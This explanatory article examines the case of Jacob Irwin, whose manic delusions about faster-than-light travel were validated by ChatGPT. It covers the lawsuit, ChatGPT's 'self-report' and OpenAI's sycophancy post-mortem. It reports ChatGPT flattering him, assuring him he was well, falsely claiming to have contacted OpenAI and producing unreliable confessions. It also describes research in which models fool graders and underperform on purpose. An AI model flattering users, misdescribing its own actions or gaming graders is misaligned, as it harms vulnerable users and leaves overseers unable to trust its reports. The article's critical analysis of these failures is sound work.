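# The Wall Street Journal's report on ChatGPT and Jacob Irwin's delusions, and OpenAI's response

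## What happened to Jacob Irwin, according to the Journal and the court file

In the spring of 2025 Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man who worked in IT, came to believe he had found a way to travel faster than light. He had developed the theory in conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whose replies praised it and treated it as sound. At the end of May doctors diagnosed him with a severe manic episode, and he spent much of the summer in and out of hospital. Julie Jargon reported the case that July in the Wall Street Journal article *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025). Irwin sued OpenAI in November.

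Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Jargon's article and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, dated 6 November 2025, in which Irwin's lawyers set out his side. The complaint's claims are allegations, and the case was far from trial in August 2026. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), the judge was then still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in the group of cases that includes Irwin's.

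### The chatbot and the illness

ChatGPT answers users' messages with a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to write a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. It can give a confident verdict on a physical theory without any calculation or experiment to support it. In spring 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and Irwin's lawyers say he used it.

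Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user, whether or not the user is right, sycophancy. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attribute it to training on human ratings, which rewards agreeable answers. ChatGPT also has a memory feature that stores information about a user and uses it in later conversations. The feature cannot by itself distinguish true information from false, so if a user's "breakthrough" is saved, ChatGPT can treat it as true in later replies.

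Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy. People in a manic episode sleep very little, talk fast, jump between ideas and take up grand projects, and they often cannot see that anything is wrong. A severe episode can include psychosis, a loss of contact with reality marked mainly by delusions or hallucinations. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychiatrists call a delusion grandiose when it concerns one's own exceptional powers or importance. Newspapers now use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions that arise or grow during heavy chatbot use, but no manual lists it as a diagnosis.

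Plenty of healthy people hold wrong theories about physics. The DSM's test for a delusion is whether the person changes the belief when shown evidence against it. That test is awkward to apply to someone who keeps asking for evidence and keeps getting the kind that supports the belief.

### The Journal's account

Irwin had used ChatGPT for a few years, mostly to solve IT problems. In March 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, he began to discuss a side interest with it: designing a propulsion system for faster-than-light travel. (Under relativity, nothing with mass can accelerate to the speed of light.) He asked the chatbot to find flaws in his theory, but by May it was confirming the theory.

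Irwin expressed doubts to ChatGPT, writing, "You sound like a hype man." ChatGPT replied that he had "built god-tier tech" and added, "That's not hype. That's history." It also offered to bring back "RationalGPT" for a bit. Jargon remarks that the log reads like an intricate role-play, and the "RationalGPT" offer shows why. Irwin told her that he had been serious throughout and had taken the answers literally. A model can produce the same sentences whether it is playing along with a story or assessing a theory, and the user can't tell from the screen which it is doing.

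Irwin planned to publish his paper on an open-access research site on 24 May, his 30th birthday. As the day approached, ChatGPT's replies grew more effusive ("Hit publish like it's a quantum detonation of truth"). When he wrote that he really hoped he wasn't crazy, ChatGPT answered, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" This reasoning is poor because people can have spells of doubt early in an episode, and those spells are the best chance to get them to a doctor.

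His parents and sister questioned the thesis over a family dinner and asked how he had tested it. He said he had run everything by ChatGPT. He behaved erratically at his birthday party, and his mother suggested that something wasn't right with him. When he told ChatGPT what she had said, it replied, "She thought you were spiraling," and "You were ascending." He was hardly sleeping or eating by then, and he asked it directly whether he was unwell. ChatGPT began its answer with "No. Not by any clinical standard", told him he was not delusional, and described him as being in "a state of extreme awareness".

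On 26 May his mother took him to an emergency room, where doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms and recorded delusions of grandeur. He agreed to enter a psychiatric hospital, left a day later against medical advice, and soon returned for a stay that Jargon puts at 17 days. After he was treated and his mother talked with him about other people with similar stories, he came to see the discovery as a fantasy the chatbot had led him into, and he deleted the app. In late June he had another manic episode and spent a few more days in hospital. Meanwhile, his mother had read through the chats and prompted ChatGPT to explain its behavior. The article's headline comes from its response.

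Jargon's stated sources are conversations with Irwin and his mother, all of his exchanges with ChatGPT from 1 May onward, and that self-report. The paper discloses at the end of the article that its owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. If the deal biased the coverage, one would expect it to favour OpenAI, and the article does not. The 1 May cut-off is a bigger limitation, because the theory took shape before then, as did whatever tone Irwin and the chatbot had settled into, and the only record of those weeks is what people remember.

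### What the lawsuit adds

In the complaint, the Tech Justice Law Project alleges that Irwin sent ChatGPT 467 messages on 18 and 19 May, and 1,460 on 21 and 22 May. The second figure averages 730 a day, or about one every two minutes around the clock. His lawyers put his total at more than 3,505 messages and say that the chatbot validated his delusions at least 1,298 times between May and August. They also say that it never challenged the physics or suggested that he see a professional.

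The lawyers also reproduce an entry from ChatGPT's memory. It recorded a severe low after a breakup, followed by "multiple major breakthroughs", including the invention of the "ChronoDrive" and the founding of a field called "Temporal Engineering". If the entry is genuine, ChatGPT was carrying Irwin's delusion into later conversations as a fact about his life. The lawyers say they saw the effect on 26 July, when Irwin returned to the chatbot after about two months away. It allegedly greeted him as "you glorious maniac" and affirmed that "we absolutely did it".

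The chats in the complaint also show how ChatGPT responded to Irwin's request for criticism, a detail missing from Jargon's account. ChatGPT wrote that the two of them had "hammered" the theory from every angle and that he had "patched or explained every concern". This was only a description of peer review, but Irwin had asked for scrutiny, and to someone without training in physics it would have looked like the result.

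The lawyers say Irwin spent 63 days in hospital between May and August. They quote a psychiatrist who saw him on 18 June and diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

### How well the record holds up

Parts of this account are inconsistent. The figure of 1,298 validations is the weakest part, because the lawyers do not explain what they counted as a validation, who counted, or whether anybody checked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a careful count takes. The researchers studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 kinds of message, distinguishing "endorses a delusion" from "offers encouragement" and "ascribes grand significance". A language model labelled all 391,562 messages, and the researchers compared a sample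 of 560 labels with their own judgements. The model agreed with the human majority 78 percent of the time. For one sensitive category, users' violent thoughts, two researchers reread every message the model had flagged and kept only 82 of 133.

So the total number of validations could be much too high or too low, but it isn't outlandish. The 3,505 messages must be Irwin's own, because the 1,927 he allegedly sent on those four days in May, plus a reply to each, would already come to 3,854. If both totals cover the same period (the lawyers don't say), about 37 percent of the replies counted as validations. In the logs that Moore and colleagues read, 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, which is only one form of flattery.

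The complaint gives two figures for Irwin's normal use, 10 to 20 messages a day in one place and 5 in another. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025), an ABC News report based partly on interviews with Irwin and his mother, gives 10 to 15. His peak of 730 messages a day was therefore between about 37 and 146 times his usual rate.

The hospital days don't add up either. The lawyers date four stays: 26 to 27 May, 28 May to 12 June, 28 June to 3 July, and 25 July to 26 August. That is 53 nights, or 57 days counting the first and last day of each stay. There may be an undated stay, or someone may have miscounted. Irwin's return to the chatbot is dated 26 July, the day after his fourth admission, so either he was using ChatGPT on the ward or one of the dates is wrong.

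The disagreement about when Irwin began discussing physics with ChatGPT matters more. The Journal reports that he was discussing his propulsion system in March. The Tech Justice Law Project describes his use through March as ordinary and work-related, and says the physics discussions had started by April. It says the timing "coincided" with two changes at OpenAI that month: an enhanced memory feature, and an update to GPT-4o that the company soon withdrew as too flattering. If the discussions started in March, the link to those changes is weaker, though one could still argue that a harmless hobby turned into something else in April. Chat logs from both months would settle the point.

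The complaint also shows signs of haste. In the pages that set out the legal claims, the lawyers twice refer to Irwin as "she" or "her" and once group him with "vulnerable minor users", presumably because they were reusing text from the other suits they filed at the same time. These errors don't affect the quoted chats or the emergency room diagnosis. But the article and the complaint are not independent sources, because both draw on the same log and the same family, and the lawyers cite the article.

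### What one case can show about cause

Even if every quotation is accurate, the quotations don't show that ChatGPT made Irwin ill, because mania by itself causes sleepless nights and floods of messages. *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes* used phone data from patients with bipolar disorder and found that they were still making more calls, talking with more people and sleeping less three weeks or more into manic and milder hypomanic episodes. The 1,460 messages of 21 and 22 May may therefore reflect how ill Irwin already was. The breakup in late 2024 may also have contributed to his illness.

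On the available account, Irwin's relapses also show that his illness did not need the chatbot to continue. He became manic again in late June, after he had deleted the app, and his admission on 25 July came a day before he returned to ChatGPT, if the lawyers' dates are right. The relapses are much weaker evidence of what set off the first episode, since an illness can outlast its trigger.

On the other side, Irwin had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. I would be easy to make too much of this.

 

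The lack of an earlier episode is weak evidence that the chatbot caused this one, since the same is true of anyone's first episode. The psychiatrist's note is stronger evidence, because the psychiatrist had examined Irwin and named the chatbot as the likely driver. But only the one line that his lawyers quote is public, and it is not publicly known whether the psychiatrist had read the chats. The note is also hard to reconcile with the emergency room's diagnosis, because the DSM reserves "brief psychotic disorder" for episodes that last less than a month and that a mood disorder, such as bipolar disorder, does not explain better. The psychiatrist also wrote the note ten days before the June relapse.

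Clinicians who have studied groups of patients tend to think chatbots worsen existing symptoms more often than they cause new ones. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a Tennessee medical centre and found 28 patients whose clinicians had noted that chatbot use worsened their psychosis. They judged the chatbot an amplifier in 18 cases, meaning it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, and a catalyst in only 3, meaning it brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so the researchers must often have concluded that the illness was already under way before the chatbot made it worse.

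Irwin only partly fits that group. Of the 28 patients, 24 had previously been in outpatient treatment and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, whereas Irwin reportedly had no psychiatric history. That brings him closer to the catalyst description. But the categories are judgements based on case notes, using a scale that nobody has clinically validated, and Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation.

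The closest published parallel is a London case described by Shah and Morrin (2026) in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history talked at length with GPT-4o while manic. When he asked what mania was, the chatbot replied that it usually comes with a loss of insight, "But you're here, checking in". ChatGPT gave Irwin nearly the same argument. Shah and Morrin, both psychiatrists, had a transcript, a full hospital assessment and accounts from people close to the patient, but still could not determine how much the chatbot had contributed, if at all. They thought the drugs he had taken were the more likely cause. Neither account of Irwin mentions comparable drug use, which removes one rival explanation but leaves sleep loss and stress, which Shah and Morrin also list as confounders.

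Sleep loss makes it hard even to ask whether ChatGPT started Irwin's mania or amplified it. *When the market asks no price* summarizes a proposal by the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard that chatbots may feed mania by reinforcing elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, increasing activity and reducing sleep. Irwin described something like this loss of sleep to ABC News. Steakin reports that Irwin believed he alone could prevent a catastrophe, and that he asked whether anyone in that position would let themselves sleep or eat. If ChatGPT's replies fed his sense of mission, the mission kept him awake, and the lost sleep deepened his mania, then the messages were both a symptom and a cause of it.

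The narrower claim that the replies kept him from help has better support. Irwin told Jargon that he would have gone to his mother if the bot had affirmed his fears. He said this in hindsight, and mania tends to weaken the insight he would have needed. But he did ask the bot, and his question is in the log. A different answer was also possible. When the London patient gave the same prompt to a different model, either another company's or another version, its reply suggested that he speak to a doctor.

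In Jargon's telling, the "clinical standard" exchange came after the birthday party, and Irwin's mother had him in an emergency room by 26 May, so a candid answer at that point might have gained a day or two. Better answers earlier could have made more difference. When Irwin asked for flaws in his theory, and when he complained of hype, he was by all accounts still weeks or days away from the crisis and open to being told that he was wrong.

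## What ChatGPT's "admission" is evidence of

The text behind the Journal's headline was ChatGPT's reply to Irwin's mother. She had been reading his chats, which ran to hundreds of pages, and typed, "please self-report what went wrong." According to the Journal, she said nothing about her son's condition. But her wording implied that something had gone wrong, and ChatGPT could apparently draw on the chats, because its answer fits them.

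ChatGPT wrote that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode", given "the illusion of sentient companionship" and let role-play blur into reality. It said it should have kept reminding Irwin that it was only a language model, with no beliefs, feelings or consciousness. It ended by expressing regret for neglecting a "higher duty to stabilize, protect and gently guide you", and added, "That is on me." The "you" is Irwin, but his mother was typing, so ChatGPT was apologizing to the wrong person unless she had asked for a message to him.

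The Journal's headline called this an admission. Its push alert to subscribers went further and called it "a stunning moment of self reflection".

### The objection to "admitted"

The day after the alert, Parker Molloy argued in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* that ChatGPT had not admitted anything. In Molloy's account, a language model had received a prompt for an analysis of wrongdoing and produced text resembling one. Emily Bender, a linguist and longtime critic of language that humanizes chatbots, wrote on social media that ChatGPT "can't admit anything, nor self-report".

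People believe confessions largely because someone who admits to a mistake may lose a job or a friend, and so probably wouldn't admit to it if it weren't true. ChatGPT loses nothing by confessing, so the usual reason to believe a confession doesn't apply.

Molloy also argues that the framing moves blame from the company to the product. When a car's brakes fail, Molloy points out, reporters investigate the manufacturer and don't write "Toyota Camry apologizes for crash". This criticism applies more to the alert, which named ChatGPT and not OpenAI, than to the article. Jargon reported that OpenAI had announced in April that it was withdrawing an overly flattering update, and that Irwin's troubling chats came in May. She also quoted Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, who said that fixing sycophancy was "being traded off against shipping new models".

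Molloy credits the Journal for this reporting but overstates the case by calling Brundage's remark the smoking gun. Brundage had left OpenAI in 2024, before the April update, and his criticism covered other AI companies too. The "admission" has not shielded OpenAI so far, since Irwin's lawyers are using a self-report against it in court. The Journal later gave the episode less prominence. *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, its awards entry for the series, summarizes Irwin's story without mentioning the self-report.

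### Apologies for things that never happened

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, showed how easily ChatGPT apologizes. In a new chat with no history, she told it that it had urged her start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and that the giraffe now spent its days stripping the campus trees. ChatGPT apologized and said it had given too much weight to "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It also apologized for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, and said it was deploying robotic ducks to lead the dinosaurs away.

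Those prompts invite a joke, and ChatGPT may have been playing along. Shane's complaint about radishes is harder to explain that way. She told ChatGPT, falsely, that it had advised her to plant them too late in the season. It apologized, said it had used timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice in future. A gardener who had forgotten the original conversation would have had no reason to doubt this account.

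Shane's examples support the claim that an apology from ChatGPT is not evidence that it did what it is apologizing for, which is narrower than her conclusion that all such apologies are meaningless. Her chats contained no record of the supposed advice, but Irwin's log does contain the flattery. A better test of the self-report would be to make the same request after a long, harmless conversation and see whether ChatGPT also confesses to a near-disaster there. Jargon does not report that anyone tried this.

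The apology may even come from the same tendency as the flattery. Both times, ChatGPT confirmed what the person typing hoped for or assumed, first a discovery in May and later a failure.

### Checking the second self-report

Irwin's lawyers attached a longer self-report to their complaint as Exhibit A. It is dated 27 July 2025, a week after the article came out. The Tech Justice Law Project presents it as the self-assessment that Irwin's mother requested, and lists six failures that ChatGPT "admitted". But the exhibit lists eight, in different words, and includes a letter to a therapist that ChatGPT says Irwin himself requested. The six may come from the earlier self-report. The lawyers don't reproduce the prompt for the exhibit, so it is unclear whether phrases like "full and unfiltered admission of responsibility" came from ChatGPT or from the person prompting it.

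Both self-reports mix statements that differ greatly in their value as evidence. Some describe the conversation, and anyone with the log can check them. Others explain why the model wrote what it did, make claims about OpenAI, or make promises about the future.

Parts of the exhibit match the chats in the complaint. For instance, ChatGPT did call Irwin "the Timelord" and go along with talk of a world where people might live forever. But the exhibit never mentions faster-than-light travel, the "ChronoDrive" or the physics paper, which were at the center of his delusion. It describes "superpowers", "mantras" and "stats" instead, possibly because ChatGPT was working from a later role-play and not from the May chats.

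The exhibit's dates are a more serious problem because they conflict with the lawyers' own account. The exhibit places the start of Irwin's mental health crisis between 10 and 18 June and faults ChatGPT for not enforcing a "safety timeout" then. According to the lawyers, the crisis came in late May, Irwin was in hospital until 12 June, and by 26 July he had been away from the chatbot for about two months. The admission therefore apparently covers conversations that never took place. The log would settle whether they did, but the discrepancy shows that even the exhibit's verifiable statements can't be relied on without checking.

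ChatGPT gave two explanations for its behavior. In the self-report that Jargon saw, it wrote, "I matched your tone and intensity". In the exhibit, it suggested that signs of acute risk may not register when users speak in "coded or fantastical language". Both sound plausible, but *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explaining an earlier answer is running a new computation, which isn't guaranteed to draw on whatever produced that answer. The model may be working out a likely story from the text, as an outsider would. "Matched your tone" is a fair description of the chats, but the log can't show whether it is also the cause, because it doesn't record the model's internal workings or training.

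In the exhibit, ChatGPT states that OpenAI has acknowledged the relevant risks in "internal publications and policy guidance", but it gives no title, date or quotation. A chatbot can't draw on its maker's internal documents unless someone has given it access to them or included them in its training data or prompt. It can also invent dealings with the company. ChatGPT falsely told another user, Allan Brooks, that it had reported his chat to OpenAI. Part of the exhibit is headed "AI Safety Logs", which a hurried reader could mistake for a company record. The lawyers need to show what OpenAI knew, and the exhibit can't help them do that.

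ChatGPT also wrote, "I will not do it again", a few lines after stating that it lacked "intent or agency". A conversation does not retrain the model. At most, the memory feature could save a note that affects later chats on the same account. The case offers a test of whether such statements predict what ChatGPT does later, because it had already produced the first self-report when Irwin returned on 26 July. According to his lawyers, it immediately resumed affirming the discovery.

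### The case for taking it seriously

The best argument for the first self-report's value is that it raised the possibility of mania when Irwin's mother had not mentioned an illness. This argument does not depend on the apology. ChatGPT had assured Irwin that he was well, but given the same chats and a different question, it could describe the danger. The clues weren't subtle, since Irwin had raised doubts about his own sanity, but that makes ChatGPT's failure to act on them during the chat look worse.

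Other research supports the idea that models can recognize these problems when asked to. When Moore and colleagues had a model label the logs of 19 harmed users, it agreed with the human raters almost as much as they agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.61 on kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge chatbot replies to users with psychosis, on questions such as whether a reply validated a delusion. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus. They also mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o itself judged such replies and human raters checked the results.

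This suggests a safeguard in which the mother's question is put to a separate model, or handled in a separate step, while the conversation is still going on. But recognizing distress is not enough. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used 4,200 generated conversations in which a simulated user became more and more distressed, either with or without a delusion. When told to assess distress before replying, models recognized it in at least 88 percent of the most serious delusional turns, but some still didn't act on it. Without that instruction, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed users to help in 37.2 percent of the most serious turns without a delusion and 8.3 percent of those with one.

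Asking the weaker models to assess distress before replying made their replies less harmful overall, but not when the user was delusional. A check for delusional beliefs, followed by written guidance on how to reply, did reduce their endorsement of delusions, but the check was unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of the delusional turns, and another model wrongly flagged 62 percent of the turns that showed only distress. Two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, rarely endorsed the delusions even without extra instructions. Aquilina and colleagues did not test GPT-4o.

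ChatGPT's self-report makes it plausible that an automatic reviewer could have caught Irwin's case, but it doesn't show that one would have. ChatGPT was answering a leading question and could see the whole episode. A reviewer in early May would have had less evidence, and would also have had to avoid flagging the many people who write science fiction or enjoy speculating about physics. One correct answer about one troubled user doesn't show how often a reviewer would raise a false alarm.

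### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to give models an incentive to report their failures honestly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the company's method, confession training. After the model answers the user, a further message asks it to report on that answer by listing the instructions it should have followed, judging whether it followed each one, and noting anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep any reward it got for cheating and get another for admitting it.

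In one example, the task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model got the lengths wrong but put "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. It admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that confessions work because an honest admission is easier to produce, and easier for the grader to verify, than a convincing lie. In the experiment with the weak grader, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, while the accuracy of its confessions to wrong word counts approached 100 percent.

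OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a later model than GPT-4o. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all its answers. The share of misbehavior that went unreported must be higher. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to report 22 percent of those cases.

Most of the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. That is a serious limit in a case like Irwin's, where the worry is that the model treated a delusion as a sound theory. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the rules it checks and still miss a problem nobody thought to ask about. On one test, designed to detect deliberate underperformance, the confessions appeared to get worse with training. A confession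 can also expose a bad reply but not prevent it, because it comes after the answer.

Barak and colleagues also found that even before confession training, the model usually didn't claim to have misbehaved when it hadn't, which favors untrained self-reports. This is a better record than Shane's chats suggest, but the researchers asked the model to check its answer against a list of requirements, while Shane told ChatGPT that it had done something wrong. Irwin's mother's request was closer to Shane's. It also covered weeks of conversation instead of one answer, and the model she asked had not had confession training.

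### Can a model see its own workings?

Confession training mostly concerns what a model did. A model's account of why it did something also raises the question of whether it can observe its own internal states at all. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He recorded a model's pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an "injected thought". The conversation contained no trace of the concept, so the model could not get the answer by reading it.

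Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials under the best settings. In 100 trials where Lindsey had added no concept, it never claimed to notice one. So some models have a limited ability to report on their internal states, but Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". He also warns that even in successful trials the model may have made up other details, such as how the thought "felt".

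Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes anything a model could work out by reading its own earlier output. Irwin's mother was asking ChatGPT about a conversation it could reread, so even an accurate answer would not show introspection. On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped predict their behavior better than explanations written by other models did. But that advantage is an average over many decisions, so it can't show whether a particular explanation is true.

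*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) also offers a small warning against taking GPT-4o's fluent answers at face value. The study asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. GPT-4o was right 25 percent of the time, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, and reported an average confidence of 86 percent. Another model, DeepSeek V4, blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations after learning the correct answers, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six. Three exam answers are too few to measure how common this is, but they show that a model can criticize itself well and still have poor judgement.

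## OpenAI's explanation of the flattery and its answer to the Irwin case

ChatGPT's explanation of why it had flattered Irwin was only a guess, but OpenAI has the records of how it trained the model. The company's fullest public explanation of ChatGPT's flattery is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on 2 May about a GPT-4o update it had just withdrawn. The post-mortem came out about three weeks before Irwin first went to hospital, so it doesn't discuss his case, but it explains how ChatGPT's default model could become more flattering without anyone intending it.

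### How user ratings weakened the check on flattery

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

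The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose the model can answer a question about a physics theory candidly or flatteringly. The main signal scores the candid answer 2 points higher, and a signal based on user ratings scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the candid answer wins by half a point. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by a point, although nobody has changed the main signal. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own.)

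OpenAI believes something like this happened in April 2025. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the use of memory and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI wrote that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what that signal measures.

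A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. People also like being agreed with, and they usually rate an answer before they know its consequences. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In that earlier post, OpenAI also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. So the April update may have added only a new signal based on ratings OpenAI already used, and withdrawing the update may not have removed their influence.

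OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called its whole explanation an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model without the ratings signal to see whether the flattery went away.

### Why the review missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality, had experienced staff chat with it, ran safety tests, and tried it with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked for harm by malicious users and bad answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide, and neither category covered a well-meaning user with an increasingly grand theory.

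The update did well in automated tests, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some staff who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user trial, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

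The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery. A model rewarded in training for pleasing users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The review's only warning came from the staff's impressions, which OpenAI gave less weight than the good test results.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Their account of the decision is less favorable to the company. Four employees said the update, which employees called HH, had beaten other candidates partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. This return rate had by then become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. In its post-mortem, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its trials track, but doesn't say that they helped this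 version win.

The two accounts also differ over how specific the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the Times places before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" understates what the team had noticed.

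A test was certainly possible. Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own was in progress.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was that behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could now block a launch, even if the company could not measure them precisely and even if user trials looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop the April update.

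OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its automated tests and user trials. It would let volunteers try some models early, check more carefully whether models followed the Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The earlier post added that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. This would probably not help someone in Irwin's position, who might well choose a flattering one.

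Most of these promises concern future launches. OpenAI had already launched the version it had just restored, which turned out to be the one involved in Irwin's case. The company said it was testing fixes for sycophancy, but it didn't commit to running the new tests on that version or to withdrawing it if it failed.

### The April update did not write the replies of 18 to 22 May

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions sent to the model along with a user's messages, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began withdrawing the update completely, which took about 24 hours. Irwin's heaviest use came almost three weeks later, between 18 and 22 May. Unless OpenAI's account of the withdrawal is wrong, the replies he received then and around his birthday on 24 May cannot have come from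 the April update.

The overly flattering version of ChatGPT could have written some of the earlier replies to Irwin, who was already discussing his theory in late April. A few days of exaggerated praise could have left traces in his chats and saved memories and raised his confidence. The Journal did not review the log for those days, which would show whether the tone changed.

The Tech Justice Law Project accepts that the flattery continued after the "purported rollback", but doesn't say why. The simplest explanation is that the restored version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which employees called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly blamed more than one recent update for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y", and the reporters count GG among them. OpenAI chose not to go back further because that would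 have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. In its post-mortem, OpenAI told users only that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", which was presumably true compared with HH, the version it had withdrawn.

GG can't be the whole explanation. Hundreds of millions of people used it, and few of their conversations can have gone the way Irwin's did. Some of the trouble also seems to predate GG, which came out in late March. During that month, Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails alerted the company to this "new behaviour".

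Memory is a second possibility. Restoring an older model doesn't by itself erase what ChatGPT has saved about a user, so a note describing the "ChronoDrive" as a real invention could go on shaping replies whichever version was running. But the note that Irwin's lawyers reproduce already mentions the finished paper. It can help explain why the delusion persisted from one chat to the next, and not how it began. Earlier notes might show more. (The complaint muddles the point by defining the memory feature as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is a different thing that researchers also call memory.)

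The length of the conversations is the explanation that best fits the dates, because Irwin was sending hundreds of messages a day by then. After many replies that treat an invention as real, a chatbot is likely to produce another. That August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. For example, a chatbot might give a suicide hotline at first and a harmful answer many messages later. Irwin's case may be different, since nobody has shown that ChatGPT ever had a working safeguard against his kind of delusion. The Journal also reported that ChatGPT had endorsed his theory before the days when Irwin sent the most messages.

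OpenAI had some warning about heavy use. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company set the idea aside for months. A reminder might not have done much for Irwin, who believed he was averting a catastrophe, but it would at least have been one message that didn't encourage him to continue.

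In the most likely account, these causes combined: the model was still too flattering, the conversation was long enough to reinforce its own tone, and saved notes carried the result into later chats. OpenAI could test this by replaying Irwin's messages to both versions of GPT-4o, with memory on and off, and cutting the conversation at different lengths. It could repeat each run many times, since the replies vary by chance. Neither of its posts describes such a test, and the Times does not mention one.

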